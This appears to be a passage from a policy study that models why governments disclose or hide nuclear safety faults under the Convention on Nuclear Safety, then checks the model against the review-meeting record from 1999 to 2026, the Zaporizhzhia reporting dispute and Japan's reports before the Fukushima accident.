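| Symbol | Meaning | Reactor valve | Air-defence battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the fault causes an accident | 0.001 | 0.01 |
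| d | Share of that risk removed by peers' advice | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| L | Loss from the accident | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| p × d × L | Expected benefit of reporting | 20 | 4 |
| c | Embarrassment and regulatory cost | 5 | 1 |
| s | Security cost of telling rivals | 0.5 | 50 |
| c + s | Cost of reporting | 5.5 | 51 |

The government with the faulty valve reports the fault because the benefit of 20 million dollars exceeds the cost of 5.5 million. But suppose its engineers know almost as much about valves as anyone abroad, so that foreign advice would remove only 2 percent of the risk. The benefit then drops to 2 million and the government does not report the fault, although an accident is as likely and would be as severe as before. If foreign advice would add nothing, d is zero, and reporting is not worthwhile however bad the accident would be.

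Fear of accidents gives a government a reason to find and fix faults. It gives a reason to report them only if other states can offer useful advice, or if the government would probably be caught hiding them. Even useful advice may not be enough, because a government that can get the same help privately from an ally or an invited team of experts does not need to tell all the other parties.

Fear of accidents gives a competent state hardly any reason to report, because its regulator repairs most of the faults it finds, which lowers p, and needs little advice, which lowers d. But admitting a repaired fault does the state little harm and may even reflect well on the regulator. One would therefore expect states to report repaired faults freely and open ones sparingly, although the guidelines ask them to concentrate on open ones.

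The battery's government stays silent because reporting would cost it far more than it would gain. Even if foreign advice removed the whole risk, the benefit would be 20 million dollars against a cost of 51 million. With d at 0.2, the loss from the accident would have to exceed 25 billion dollars for reporting to be worthwhile. A loss that large is conceivable if shooting down the airliner could start a war, so the motive to disclose is strongest for faults that could be catastrophic for the state itself.

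For the battery, d and s also tend to rise together. Foreign engineers cannot help much unless they know what kind of jamming confuses the software, which is exactly what a hostile air force would want to know. If the government reported only that a fault exists, the advice it received would be almost worthless. By contrast, a detailed description of the valve is useful to other operators but gives a foreign military very little information.

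L includes harm to other countries only to the extent that the government expects to owe compensation or damage its relations with them. A neighbour downwind would therefore want a report in many cases where the operating state would not. This was a sound reason for the three governments without reactors to ask for binding standards and an international regulator during the negotiations.

### If others may find out anyway

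Governments cannot always count on keeping a fault secret. Let q be the chance that others discover it anyway, through an accident, a journalist or a disgruntled engineer, and let K be the extra damage from having hidden it. If discovery would come too late for advice to help, a silent government still faces the full accident risk, and with probability q it also pays c, s and K. It does better to report when

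p × d × L + q × K > (1 − q) × (c + s)

When q is zero, this is the earlier inequality. A higher q makes the penalty for concealment more likely, and it also makes silence less valuable because the secret may not last. In the valve example, if foreign advice is worth only 2 million dollars, the chance of discovery is 30 percent, and discovery would cost the government an extra 10 million, the left side is 5 million and the right side is 3.85 million, so the government reports after all. With the same K, the battery's government would report only if the chance of discovery were above 77 percent.

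Treaty designers can sometimes raise q, as they did with oil tankers. For more than two decades, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but violations were hard to observe, and tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules agreed in 1978 required separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credits greater transparency, while Downs and colleagues stress the threat of detention, which cost an operator about 20,000 dollars a day. Both were probably necessary, because q × K is small if either factor is small.

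The convention adds little to q, the risk of exposure, because it provides for no inspectors and its debates are confidential. Most of that risk comes from domestic institutions, such as a free press, a parliament that asks questions, or a regulator that publishes its findings. If so, the most reliable reports will come from states where the reports matter least, because foreigners could learn much the same from the newspapers.

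The US government hoped that peer pressure and public scrutiny would encourage states to meet international standards. In the model, their effect on honesty depends on which faults draw the most criticism. If reviewers and journalists mainly criticise the faults that a government admits, they raise c, and the government learns to admit fewer. They encourage honesty when they reserve their harshest criticism for faults that a government is found to have hidden, which raises K.

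Reviewers could also treat every gap in a report as an admission of fault. A state with only minor faults would then report them to avoid suspicion of something worse, and only the states with the most to hide would prefer to stay silent. But this works only if reviewers know that a state has something to disclose, and the secrecy exemption in Article 27 gives every government a lawful and innocent reason to leave gaps.

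### Repeated meetings and lenient reviewers

Because the parties meet every three years, a government might accept the harm of reporting a fault now so that others will report theirs next time and it can learn from their plants. The simplest strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, in which a state begins by cooperating and then copies what the other side did last. The delay between meetings is only a modest obstacle, since at an interest rate of 5 percent, a benefit that arrives in three years is worth about 86 percent as much as the same benefit today.

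The more serious problem is that other states cannot see what a report leaves out. A short list of faults may come from a safe plant or a secretive government, and a state that cannot tell which does not know when to retaliate. Downs suggests that when information is this poor, states should wait for stronger evidence before punishing a suspected violation, or they will punish the innocent and start a cycle of retaliation. Under the convention, that evidence might never arrive. The parties also circulate their reports to all other parties, so a candid state cannot withhold its lessons from one it suspects of hiding faults. And with so many parties, each has little reason to retaliate itself.

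Reciprocity is much more effective at keeping reviewers polite. Everyone in the room hears a hostile question, and the delegation that has to answer it knows whom to retaliate against. The state that asks it bears the whole risk of retaliation but shares the benefit of a safer reactor abroad with everyone else downwind. If delegations expect one another to be gentle, each does best by being gentle too, even without an explicit agreement. Reshuffling the country groups makes it harder for two states to trade favours, but it does much less to prevent a general custom of lenient review.

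Leniency encourages honesty by lowering c, since a government that expects sympathetic reviewers has less to fear from admitting a fault. But sympathetic reviewers also ask fewer searching questions. This lowers d, because their advice is less useful, and q, because they are less likely to notice a gap. The balance will vary from fault to fault. A regulator that already wants to discuss a staffing shortage may need only a friendly audience, but a lack of searching questions helps a government that wants to conceal a dangerous plant.

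### What the model leaves out

The government in the model knows about the fault and estimates p honestly. Real officials may have convinced themselves that the valve cannot stick, in which case they put p at zero and sincerely write a false report. They may also avoid ordering a study so that they never have to decide whether to disclose its results. A high c or s can therefore discourage a government from looking for faults as well as from reporting them, which weakens even the part of the argument that relies on self-interest.

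The model also treats the state as a single decision-maker. An operator may bear most of the embarrassment and regulatory cost of a report, while the public would bear most of the loss from an accident. An understaffed regulator may welcome foreign criticism because it helps the regulator get money from the finance ministry, which makes c negative for the regulator. The content of a report then depends on who writes it and who can cut parts of it.

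Downs uses the same kind of division to question the managerial school's distinction between incapacity and evasion. The leaders who sign a treaty cannot fully supervise the officials who carry it out, and those officials may find it easier to do less than they could. Leaders often pay for better oversight only after a scandal. A regulator may therefore be weak because someone preferred it that way, and if poor performance brings foreign aid, a government has less reason to improve. The managerial remedy can still be right in some cases, since some regulators do lack money and training.

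The model also has no term for duty. Chayes and Chayes thought that states feel bound by treaties they have ratified and that bureaucracies follow rules largely by habit. A conscientious regulator may report a fault simply because the guidelines ask for it, even when the calculation favours silence.

Chernobyl shows that governments can also stay silent when the calculation favours reporting. Downs lists notification procedures for nuclear accidents among the agreements that need no enforcement, because no state gains by breaking them. Even before the notification convention, the Soviet government should have seen that its neighbours would detect the fallout, which put q close to one and left almost nothing to gain from silence. It kept silent at first anyway, perhaps because its leaders misjudged the risk of discovery or because officials lower down were slow to tell them how bad the accident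 was.

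## The record of the review meetings, 1999 to 2026

Thirteen states sent no report in 2026: Angola, Benin, Bolivia, Cambodia, Congo, Lebanon, Liberia, Libya, Madagascar, Mali, Moldova, Myanmar and Tunisia. None of them has a nuclear power plant, so they had no dangerous one to conceal, and their honesty mattered less than that of states with plants. The convention still obliges them to report, mostly on how they would cope with an accident in a neighbouring country, but a small government with a handful of radiation specialists may see little point in doing so. The managerial school would call this incapacity, and it is probably right.

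### Attendance and missing reports

The parties have held nine regular review meetings. The table gives figures for seven of them, with a dash where the sources give no number.

| Meeting | Parties | Attended | Sent no report | Asked no written question | Written questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 50 | 45 (90%) | – | – | – |
| 2005 | 56 | 51 (91%) | – | – | – |
| 2008 | 61 | 55 (90%) | 4 | – | over 4,000 |
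| 2011 | 72 | 61 (85%) | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 80 | 77 (96%) | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 91 | 81 (89%) | 8 | 30 | 5,112 |
| 2026 | 98 | 87 (89%) | 13 | 33 | 5,481 |

The 1999 figures come from the IAEA, which counted 50 ratifications at the time of the first meeting. According to GAO, only 46 of those states had to report that year. The 2005 attendance figure comes from Scoop's *Meeting On Nuclear Power Plant Safety Ends At UN Atomic Agency*, and the 2011 figure from an IAEA notice (2011). In 2017, 77 of the 80 parties came to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. The parties' summary reports cover the other three meetings, beginning with the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report of the 4th Review Meeting of the Contracting Parties* (2008).

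More Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety attended the 2023 review meeting than any earlier one, and their summary report called participation the highest to date, but the share of parties attending had been higher in 2017. The parties had abandoned the meeting planned for 2020 because of the pandemic, so six years passed between review meetings, which the treaty requires at least every three years.

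The share of parties that sent no report rose from 7 percent in 2008 to 13 percent in 2026. Angola, Benin, Bolivia, Congo and Libya sent none in either 2023 or 2026, and Libya also sent none for the cancelled meeting. Liberia joined after the 2023 meeting. Its accession enlarged the membership, which the president of the 2026 meeting praised as a sign of collective resolve, but Liberia sent no report, questions or delegation.

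The 2026 record looks very different without counting the states that have no nuclear plants. The Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety named the states that fell short. The next table shows which of them are among the 37 parties with plants and which have none.

| In the 2026 cycle | 37 parties with plants | 61 parties without |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed away from the meeting | 0 | 11 |
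| Came but gave no presentation | 0 | 8 |
| Sent no report | 0 | 13 |
| Sent the report late | 1 (China) | 10 |
| Asked no written question | 2 (Mexico, Kazakhstan) | 31 |
| Did not respond to the questions they received | 1 (Bangladesh) | 2 (Lebanon, Tunisia) |

Every party with a nuclear power plant sent a report, attended and gave a presentation. Mexico was the only state with an operating plant that asked no other party any questions. Kazakhstan also asked none, but its only power reactor shut down decades ago. Bangladesh deserves the most attention. It is building its first plant, so its answers would have been useful to other states, and in 2023 it had also missed the session in which its country group was to discuss its report. Its regulator may simply have been too busy.

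The enforcement school would predict this pattern, since sending a report and a delegation every three years is cheap for a state that can afford a reactor. But the same pattern would appear if these states cared deeply about safety and reported everything they knew, so attendance does not show which explanation is correct.

The figures also leave out Iran, which never joined the convention and appears on neither the list of parties that attended in 2026 nor the list of those that stayed away. Its absence shows that a treaty that asks little can attract almost every country and still miss the government that others most want to question. Several parties told GAO in 2009 and 2010 that they wanted Iran to ratify the convention, because without it they had little or no insight into how the country was developing its nuclear power programme. Iran was then about to start its first power reactor,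 at Bushehr, and was the only country with a nuclear power programme outside the treaty.

### Questions, answers and findings

In the 2026 cycle, 65 parties asked 5,481 written questions, an average of 84 each. According to the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the recipients answered 5,246 on time and 156 late, and left 79 unanswered. ASNR, the French regulator, had staff from its regional divisions read foreign reports and draft questions for more than 80 countries.

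In 2023 the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety acknowledged that governments had answered some questions "without technical substance". They did not say how many such answers there were or which governments gave them. The total of 4,896 answers received on time and the answer rate of nearly 99 percent both include these answers.

In 2026 the country groups agreed on 22 Good Practices, 207 Areas of Good Performance, 164 Challenges and 57 Suggestions. The 2023 figures were 15, 241, 201 and 61. The 79 parties that gave presentations in 2026 therefore received, on average, about two Challenges and fewer than one Suggestion each. Suggestions are the only category that refers to the treaty's obligations.

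The number of Challenges can rise because plants are worse, reviewers are stricter or governments are franker, so its fall does not show that plants had become safer. A state that hides its problems will tend to receive fewer Challenges. The groups also applied different standards. Two of the fifteen Good Practices in 2023 were identical, although the category is meant for things that few others do. At an extraordinary meeting between the two reviews, the parties introduced checklists to make Good Practices and Areas of Good Performance more consistent, but in 2026 they again noted that methods and outcomes differed from group to group.

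States seek some of the praise they receive at review meetings. The officers of the 2023 meeting discussed how many Good Practices and Areas of Good Performance had been proposed by reviewers or in national reports before the meeting, and considered whether future meetings should limit such proposals. In 2026, Lithuania presented its own emergency preparedness as a good practice, according to VATESI's *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Seeking praise is not dishonest, but it leads a state to write a different report than it would if it wanted help with a fault.

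Suppose the state with the air-defence battery belonged to a similar scheme and left the failed airliner test out of its report. It sends the report on time, answers a hundred questions about training and staffing, and accepts two Challenges on recruitment. In the statistics, it would look as good as a state that had disclosed the test, and possibly better, because the honest state would probably have received a third Challenge.

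The absence of exposed falsehoods is also weak evidence. Parties submitted 85 reports for the 2026 meeting. If ten of them concealed a serious fault and reviewers had a 5 percent chance of noticing each one, the chance that they would notice none would be about 60 percent (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times). If they had a 30 percent chance of noticing each one, that figure would drop below 3 percent. The absence of exposed falsehoods is therefore reassuring only if reviewers are good at finding omissions, which nobody has measured. Because the sessions are closed, the public might hear nothing even if reviewers found all ten.

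In the summary report of their 2008 meeting, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety noted that they "had to rely on the accuracy and completeness of the information" each state supplied, and that reviewing the safety of individual plants was not their task. In the same report, they recorded a high degree of compliance, based on their own accounts.

The review meetings could also produce unwelcome findings. The 2008 meeting recorded that the separation between the regulator and the bodies promoting nuclear energy might not be fully effective in some countries, though as usual it did not name them.

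### Which reports the public can read

Publication could help make up for what the reviewers don't know. An engineer who works at the plant would notice at once if a report left out a flooded pump room, which a foreign delegate might miss. Publishing a report therefore raises q, the chance in the earlier model that somebody discovers a hidden fault, provided people in the country are free to speak.

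In the first decade, about half the parties published their national reports. GAO found 23 reports on the IAEA's public website for the 1999 meeting, 28 for 2002 and 30 for 2005. For 2008 it gives the number as 26 in one place and 28 in another, both lower than in 2005, although membership had grown. Eight countries that had posted their reports in 2005, including Belgium, South Korea and Japan, did not do so in 2008. Even fewer governments published their answers to written questions. Three did so for the first meeting, eleven for the second, six for the third and five for the fourth.

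The United States was among the countries whose answers were missing from the IAEA site, although its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said they had always been on the NRC's own site. GAO's auditors raised this with NRC officials on 15 March 2010, and the answers were online two days later. Nobody seems to have been hiding them. The convention gives no one outside the process the job of pointing out such lapses, though this episode shows that a willing government can correct one quickly when told.

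The parties later made publication the default. World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* reported that every party's report was public for the first time after the 2017 meeting. All the reports written for the cancelled 2020 meeting also went online. When the 2026 meeting opened, only twelve reports were on the IAEA's public site: those of Argentina, Belarus, Canada, the Czech Republic, France, Italy, Latvia, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Some parties had published on national websites instead. The rest were due online on 23 July, except where a government objected. The parties adopted their summary report in April, too early for it to record any objections.

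Of the trends in the record, the publication of national reports is the most encouraging for honesty. But a government that knows the public will read its report may remove embarrassing statements as well as correct careless ones, and a reader who sees only the final version cannot tell which it did.

### What auditors and participants thought

In January 1997, before the review process began, auditors at the US General Accounting Office raised doubts about it. They reported that the United States had wanted specialist committees to review the reports by subject, with one committee examining, say, the siting and design of every country's plants. France and Britain proposed groups of countries instead, arguing that a small group could examine a whole report more thoroughly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission worried that country groups would waste expertise. The United States had spent about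 $89 million on improving Soviet-designed reactors, yet it would not be in the same group as Russia or Ukraine, which ran most of them.

The parties partly addressed this complaint by letting outsiders speak. At least one group did so in 2005, and by 2008, according to NRC officials, any party could question any other. These changes did not resolve GAO's deeper doubt. In March 1999, a month before the first meeting, GAO had testified that it was unclear how peer pressure would bring about change or whether the reports would contain enough information.

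Between October and December 2009, GAO sent a questionnaire to 64 parties, and 32 completed it. It also interviewed representatives of 17 parties, eight of which had not returned the questionnaire, so it heard from 40 in all. The 32 respondents operated more than 92 percent of the world's power reactors. Nearly all of them found the convention very or somewhat useful for safety, both at home and worldwide. Some of the other results in GAO's 2010 report were more mixed.

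| View or experience | Share of the 32 respondents |
|---|---|
| Lack of resources kept them from sending people to every country group | More than three-quarters |
| National reports had improved over the past ten years | Three-quarters |
| The public should probably or definitely not observe the review meetings | About two-thirds |
| The convention had greatly improved communication about safety | More than half |
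| The lack of performance metrics limited the convention's usefulness | Half |
| Lack of resources limited their ability to attend review meetings | Half |
| Lack of resources limited their ability to write a national report | Almost half |
| They measured their own progress with metrics | A quarter |

The answers on resources support the managerial school, particularly because states with established nuclear programmes complained about writing the report, as did states with none. But a government that preferred not to write much would give the same answers. Some of the parties that GAO interviewed said the confidentiality of the review made their reports more comprehensive, which is the IAEA's argument for closed sessions. Those interviews took place before publication of the reports became the default, so it is hard to know whether the effect lasted.

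Handl had no example of a state that changed its behaviour under questioning, and GAO's interviews come closer to providing one. Representatives of China and Pakistan credited the convention with influencing their governments to make their regulators more independent and effective. The United States, after questions about its 2008 report, agreed to discuss stricter limits on radiation exposure with state governments and plant licensees. Both examples rest on officials' statements about their own countries, and the United States agreed only to hold discussions. But the Chinese and Pakistani statements concern Article 8, which sets out one of the treaty's more important duties, and neither government had an obvious need to credit outside influence.

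Candour may also sometimes have helped countries obtain aid. In 1997 an IAEA deputy director general told GAO that countries with the worst safety problems might use the review to obtain more aid, although American officials expected few such requests. In 2010 a Ukrainian official told GAO that taking part had made other countries more aware of the problems with Ukraine's ageing Soviet-designed reactors. At the time Western governments were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reactors like these. A regulator in that position gains from describing its faults, though GAO did not trace any grant to a national report.

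The convention had achieved much less on the plants that had caused most concern during the negotiations. Russia was still running eleven reactors of the Chernobyl type in 2010. Its regulators told GAO that they had upgraded the reactors adequately and would keep them in service for the foreseeable future. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia had closed eight older Soviet-designed reactors because the European Union made closure a condition of membership. Participants could sincerely believe that the review had strengthened safety even though the most dangerous plants had stayed open or closed for a different reason.

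In its published questionnaire, GAO came close to asking the parties whether they thought the reports were honest. It asked them whether most of the 2008 reports were likely to contain "descriptions and acknowledgement of problems" and whether peer review encouraged "greater accuracy". In its main report, GAO wrote that most respondents thought the process was likely to encourage detailed, comprehensive and accurate information. It also reported favourable results for technical detail and for follow-up on earlier issues, but it did not separately report the answers about acknowledging problems.

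Even a unanimous answer would have been weak evidence. A delegate can vouch for the accuracy of his own country's report, and perhaps for that of a neighbour whose plants he has visited. He knows most other countries' plants only through their reports and answers, so he would think better of a report that skilfully left out a problem. The respondents were also assessing their own work and that of colleagues they would meet again in 2011. GAO's promise of anonymity should have made them less inclined to be polite, but they still could not report what they did not know. Fifteen months after the survey closed, the accident at Fukushima began to reveal how much Japan's reports had missed.

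The parties have since run surveys of their own. A 2020 survey covered how well recent changes to the review were working, and in April 2026 the parties instructed the presidency of the meeting to carry out another, focused on the changes made during that cycle. As tests of truthfulness, these surveys have the same weakness as GAO's, because the same people answer questions about the same procedure. They are still a sensible way to improve a timetable.

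Half of GAO's respondents wanted performance metrics, which was a better idea and close to the common indicators that Stoiber had proposed. GAO pointed out that the operators' association already published indicators for eleven areas. A government can falsify a number, but numbers are harder to leave vague than prose, and outsiders may be able to check them against other records. GAO recommended that the State Department promote metrics in the national reports, and the department generally agreed.

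### Lithuania and the plant at Ostrovets

Most reviews take place between governments that have no dispute about each other's reactors, but Lithuania and Belarus do. Lithuania has long objected to the Belarusian nuclear power plant near Ostrovets, chiefly because of its site, which is about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. Lithuania removed the last spent fuel from the reactor units of its own closed plant, at Ignalina, in April 2022. It is now in much the same position as the three governments without reactors that wanted binding standards during the treaty negotiations.

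Under the treaty, Lithuania can do little to press its complaint beyond asking questions, because a neighbour's right to data for its own safety analysis covers only proposed plants. The draw for the 2026 meeting also put Lithuania and Belarus in different groups. According to ASNR, whose commissioner Olivier Dubois chaired Lithuania's group, the other members included Ukraine, Canada and Poland but not Belarus.

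Lithuania therefore wrote about the part of the problem it controls. According to VATESI, the Lithuanian regulator, the 2026 report dealt mainly with emergency preparedness, including preparedness for an accident at the Belarusian plant. Other parties sent 53 questions about it. The dispute over the plant's safety thus entered the record as an account of how well Lithuania could respond to an accident there.

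That account has some value, since other states can advise on sirens and evacuation routes even if they cannot inspect the reactor. But it does not test what Belarus wrote. The summary report of April 2026 does not discuss the plant. The closest it gets is a general paragraph on the cross-border effects of accidents and the need for clear and timely communication. The parties had already recorded in 2008 that getting adequate and timely information about incidents in neighbouring countries remained a challenge.

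Belarus was one of the twelve states whose reports were public when the meeting opened. Lithuania was not among them, although it has published its answers to other parties' questions. Early publication is usually a good sign, but it is weaker evidence from Belarus than from Switzerland, because a government that can silence its own engineers and journalists takes less risk by publishing.

### Two claims to report on Zaporizhzhia

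Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant in March 2022, a year before the delayed review meeting. In its 2023 national presentation, Ukraine described the consequences as a challenge. The summary report said that one unnamed party could only partly fulfil its responsibilities for the safety of its installations because of "the ongoing armed conflict in the country". A separate passage mentioned the situation in Ukraine and the help from other parties.

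Forty-one parties, including Ukraine, the United States, Japan and Euratom, objected to the summary report. In their *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (European External Action Service, 2023), they regretted that it "does not accurately reflect" the discussions about the risks from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, particularly from the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. They wrote that every country group had discussed the subject.

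Eighty-one parties attended that meeting, so about half of them publicly disputed the accuracy of a report it had just adopted by consensus. Any one of them could have blocked the report, but they evidently preferred a weak text and a separate protest to no text at all, which is a reasonable choice for a diplomat. Adoption by consensus therefore shows only that every government was willing to let a summary report pass, even if some thought it inaccurate.

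By 2026 Ukraine and Russia disagreed about who was entitled to report on the plant. Ukraine reported that it had lost control of the plant and could not fully comply. Russia claimed that the plant was now under its jurisdiction and attempted to report on it, according to the *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting*. This account comes from an opponent of Russia, but the dispute over reporting also affected the summary report.

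Britain argued that under Article 4 only Ukraine may report on the plant, because a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates an installation cannot report on it credibly. It asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting, which it warned could undermine the whole review. Britain added that the IAEA has consistently treated the plant as Ukrainian.

The officers of the 2026 meeting tried to keep sovereignty out of the discussion. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had urged the parties in 2023 to consider how to avoid a nuclear accident in wartime. In 2026 he again warned that conflict must not compromise nuclear safety, but he also asked them to take geopolitical disputes elsewhere. The meeting's president, Faizan Mansoor of Pakistan, called for a "highly technical, constructive and non-political environment". This advice was difficult to follow because an army controls the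 regulator's access to the Zaporizhzhia plant, and such access is a technical matter.

The review procedure helped a little by separating Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine's country group included Lithuania but not Russia, so Russia had no vote on the group's review of Ukraine. The summary report, however, needed both countries' agreement. ASNR recalls that much of the debate on the draft concerned Ukraine and reflected "opposing positions among States", but considers the final text technical and substantial.

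The text that survived in the 2026 report is more precise than the 2023 text in mentioning the loss of control over an installation as well as the armed conflict. Its heading is vaguer, because it refers only to extraordinary circumstances and armed conflicts, while the 2023 heading referred to the extraordinary circumstances in Ukraine. Britain had asked the meeting to reject Russia's claim, but the meeting neither accepted nor rejected it.

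The footnote on the dispute mentions only "disagreeing statements on the reporting on ZNPP", the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and does not specify whose reporting the statements rejected. VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, told Lithuanian readers that a number of countries disagreed with the reference to the plant in "the other country's report", meaning Russia's. A Russian official could read the same footnote as an objection to Ukraine's report, so both governments could accept the wording.

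Consensus kept Russia and Ukraine in the same review, which may help if the plant ever has an accident. It did not help outsiders judge either country's account of the plant's condition, because the reviewers had no inspection of their own to compare with the two accounts.

Ukraine admitted unusually plainly that it could not fully comply. This appears to be the kind of candour the convention was meant to encourage, but Ukraine would have had good reason to make the admission even under a treaty that gave governments no incentive to admit faults of their own. By making it, Ukraine placed the blame on an enemy, supported its claim to the plant and attracted offers of help.

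## Japan's reports before the Fukushima accident

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi began with a natural disaster, not an attack. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast, and the plant's running reactors shut down as intended. Then a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high flooded the site. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had put emergency generators and switchboards in the basements, and only one generator kept working. Three reactors lost their cooling, and the accident reached level 7, the highest on the international scale.

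Six months before the accident, Japan had submitted its national report for the review meeting of April 2011. Inquiries into the accident later established much of what the regulator and TEPCO had known, so outsiders can check the report against evidence that its authors did not control, a test that no other report under the convention has undergone.

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated power reactors, prepared most of the Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010), with help from other ministries and the power companies' federation. Three years earlier, ten senior regulators from nine countries had spent a week examining NISA at Japan's invitation. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes their visit as "neither an inspection nor an audit", but the visit covered many of the same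 topics as the national report.

In *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the lawyer Čavoški (2013) argued that Japan had breached the convention. The argument drew on a government investigation, an IAEA fact-finding mission and the harshest inquiry after the accident, which was conducted by a commission of the Diet, Japan's parliament.

### The regulator on its own independence

Article 8 requires an effective separation between regulating nuclear energy and promoting it. NISA belonged to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power through its energy agency. The 2010 report disclosed this arrangement, describing NISA as a "special organization" of the energy agency and including a chart that showed both bodies under the same minister. It also stated that NISA made its decisions without the energy agency's involvement, and that the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate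 body in the Cabinet Office, checked NISA's work.

The visiting regulators had also found NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. Their formal recommendation on institutions was to clarify how NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission divided their work. They noticed that some NISA officials spent part of their careers in other departments of the ministry, but treated this as a temporary loss of expertise and did not ask whether officials who expected to move on to those departments would be reluctant to offend them. Čavoški writes that the mission raised concerns about NISA's independence and that Japan disregarded its recommendations, which overstates what the mission found.

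The Diet's commission called NISA's independence "a mockery" and concluded that the industry had captured its regulator. Čavoški also cites press reports from 2011 that NISA had asked power companies to arrange pro-nuclear questions at government seminars. In the national report, NISA had listed symposia and "two-way dialogue" with local residents among its public activities. Some of its requests to the companies probably came before September 2010, in which case its officials knew about them and left them out of the report. A foreign reader could learn from the chart that one minister was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and overseeing its safety, but not how his officials behaved.

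The report was also selective about the 2007 mission. It reproduced much of the mission's executive summary almost word for word, including the thanks for NISA's "open, transparent and learning attitude", but left out the lists of good practices and high-priority recommendations that followed, and so omitted some praise as well as the criticism. But when the report described an IAEA visit to the Mihama power plant in 2009, it included a full table of what the visitors had told the company to improve. NISA was more forthcoming about advice to a company it regulated than about advice to itself. The omission was mild, because NISA gave the web address of the mission's report and readers could look up the missing lists there.

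### Tsunamis and earthquakes

Article 17 requires a state to evaluate the hazards of each site and to re-evaluate them as necessary. Japan's six-page chapter on siting does not mention tsunamis, although the word appears elsewhere in the report, in the name of an advisory working group. According to the chapter, applicants had to assess weather, soil, earthquakes and "hydraulic status", and important equipment had to withstand the most severe natural conditions that designers anticipated. The only result of re-evaluation it gave was that the sites were large, so changes in the surrounding population or land use were unlikely to matter.

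In June 2011 the IAEA's fact-finding mission concluded that Japan had underestimated the tsunami hazard at several sites. Čavoški traces how this happened at Fukushima Daiichi. The original 1966 licence assumed a wave of 3.1 metres. A 2002 assessment, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, increased the figure to 5.7 metres, and TEPCO responded by raising the seawater pumps and some generators at one reactor. TEPCO also calculated that the plant should be able to withstand a wave of more than 15 metres, but did not change the defences. NISA received the 2002 assessment and gave no instructions. It received further tsunami results from TEPCO in September 2009 and March 2011, and again gave no instructions.

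NISA therefore had tsunami results for this plant a year before it finished a report that did not discuss tsunamis. Čavoški does not say what wave height the 2009 results predicted, and TEPCO may have known much more than NISA. Even so, the report omitted a subject that Article 17 plainly covers and on which NISA had recent information.

Although the report covered 54 reactors, it went into as much detail about another plant, TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, as describing a sea wall would have required. An earthquake in July 2007 had shaken that plant harder than its designers had allowed for. The Government of Japan listed the acceleration recorded at each of the seven reactors, in three directions, beside the value assumed in the design. At Unit 1 the highest reading was 680 gal (a gal is one centimetre per second squared), against a design value of 273.

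The account of that earthquake shows Japan's reporting at its best. Water slopped out of the spent-fuel pools of all seven reactors, and a little radioactive water drained into the sea. A deformed door kept staff out of the emergency response room. TEPCO found 3,600 departures from the required condition of the plant, 85 of them important for safety. Japan reported all this and explained how NISA decided that two of the reactors could run again. But by then Japan had received three IAEA missions about the earthquake and hosted a workshop on it for 335 people, so it risked very little by being candid in the national report. This fits the earlier expectation that governments will report repaired faults more freely than unresolved ones.

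The claim closest to being false concerns the seismic checks at other plants. In September 2006, after the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guide, NISA told the companies to re-examine their existing reactors. In its 2010 report, Japan assured other parties that this work was "steadily progressing". Čavoški writes that, according to the Diet's commission, NISA had accepted an interim check from TEPCO that covered only the reactor building and seven of many other important safety installations, and later approved postponing further checks until 2016. Čavoški gives no date for that approval. If it came by September 2010, NISA knew the assurance was false for Fukushima Daiichi. If it came later, the report was merely optimistic about a very incomplete check.

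### The accident that was "technologically inconceivable"

A severe accident goes beyond what a plant's designers planned for and badly damages the reactor core. On page 131 of its national report, the Government of Japan claimed that Japanese safety measures could make such an accident so unlikely that "its actual occurrence would be technologically inconceivable", and that extra precautions would only reduce an already low risk.

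The companies had voluntarily taken some precautions, following advice that the Nuclear Safety Commission first issued in 1992. At reactors of the Fukushima type, they had added ways to vent the containment, inject water from other systems and draw electricity from a neighbouring reactor. They had also calculated the probability of severe accidents, but the results they reported to NISA covered only "internal events", failures that begin inside the plant, such as a broken pump. A tsunami is an external event, and it can disable the backup equipment of a reactor and its neighbour at the same time.

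The IAEA mission had identified part of the problem. It recorded that Japan had no legal rules for accidents beyond the design basis, because Japan thought prevention made its plants safe enough. The mission suggested that NISA "continue to develop" a systematic approach to such accidents. This was mild wording for so large a gap, and a suggestion ranked below a recommendation. The mission was more critical of how Japan learned from events abroad. It observed that events at foreign plants had usually not led to countermeasures in Japan, and that the Japanese seemed to struggle to see such events as relevant until something similar happened at home.

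Japan's claim about severe accidents looks like a sincere error. A government trying to deceive foreign regulators would be unlikely to choose a word as rash as "inconceivable", and Japan had given the visitors a similar account three years earlier. But the error was also hard to correct, because officials who think a severe accident cannot happen have little reason to order a study of how a tsunami might cause one.

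The same confidence probably explains why Japan reported in the siting chapter that its plants had "no impact on neighboring countries" and that it therefore saw no need for a procedure to consult them. In April 2011 the authorities allowed contaminated water from Fukushima Daiichi to be released into the sea. According to Čavoški, Japan sent notice several minutes after the release had begun, and later acknowledged that it had not always shared such information with its neighbours in advance.

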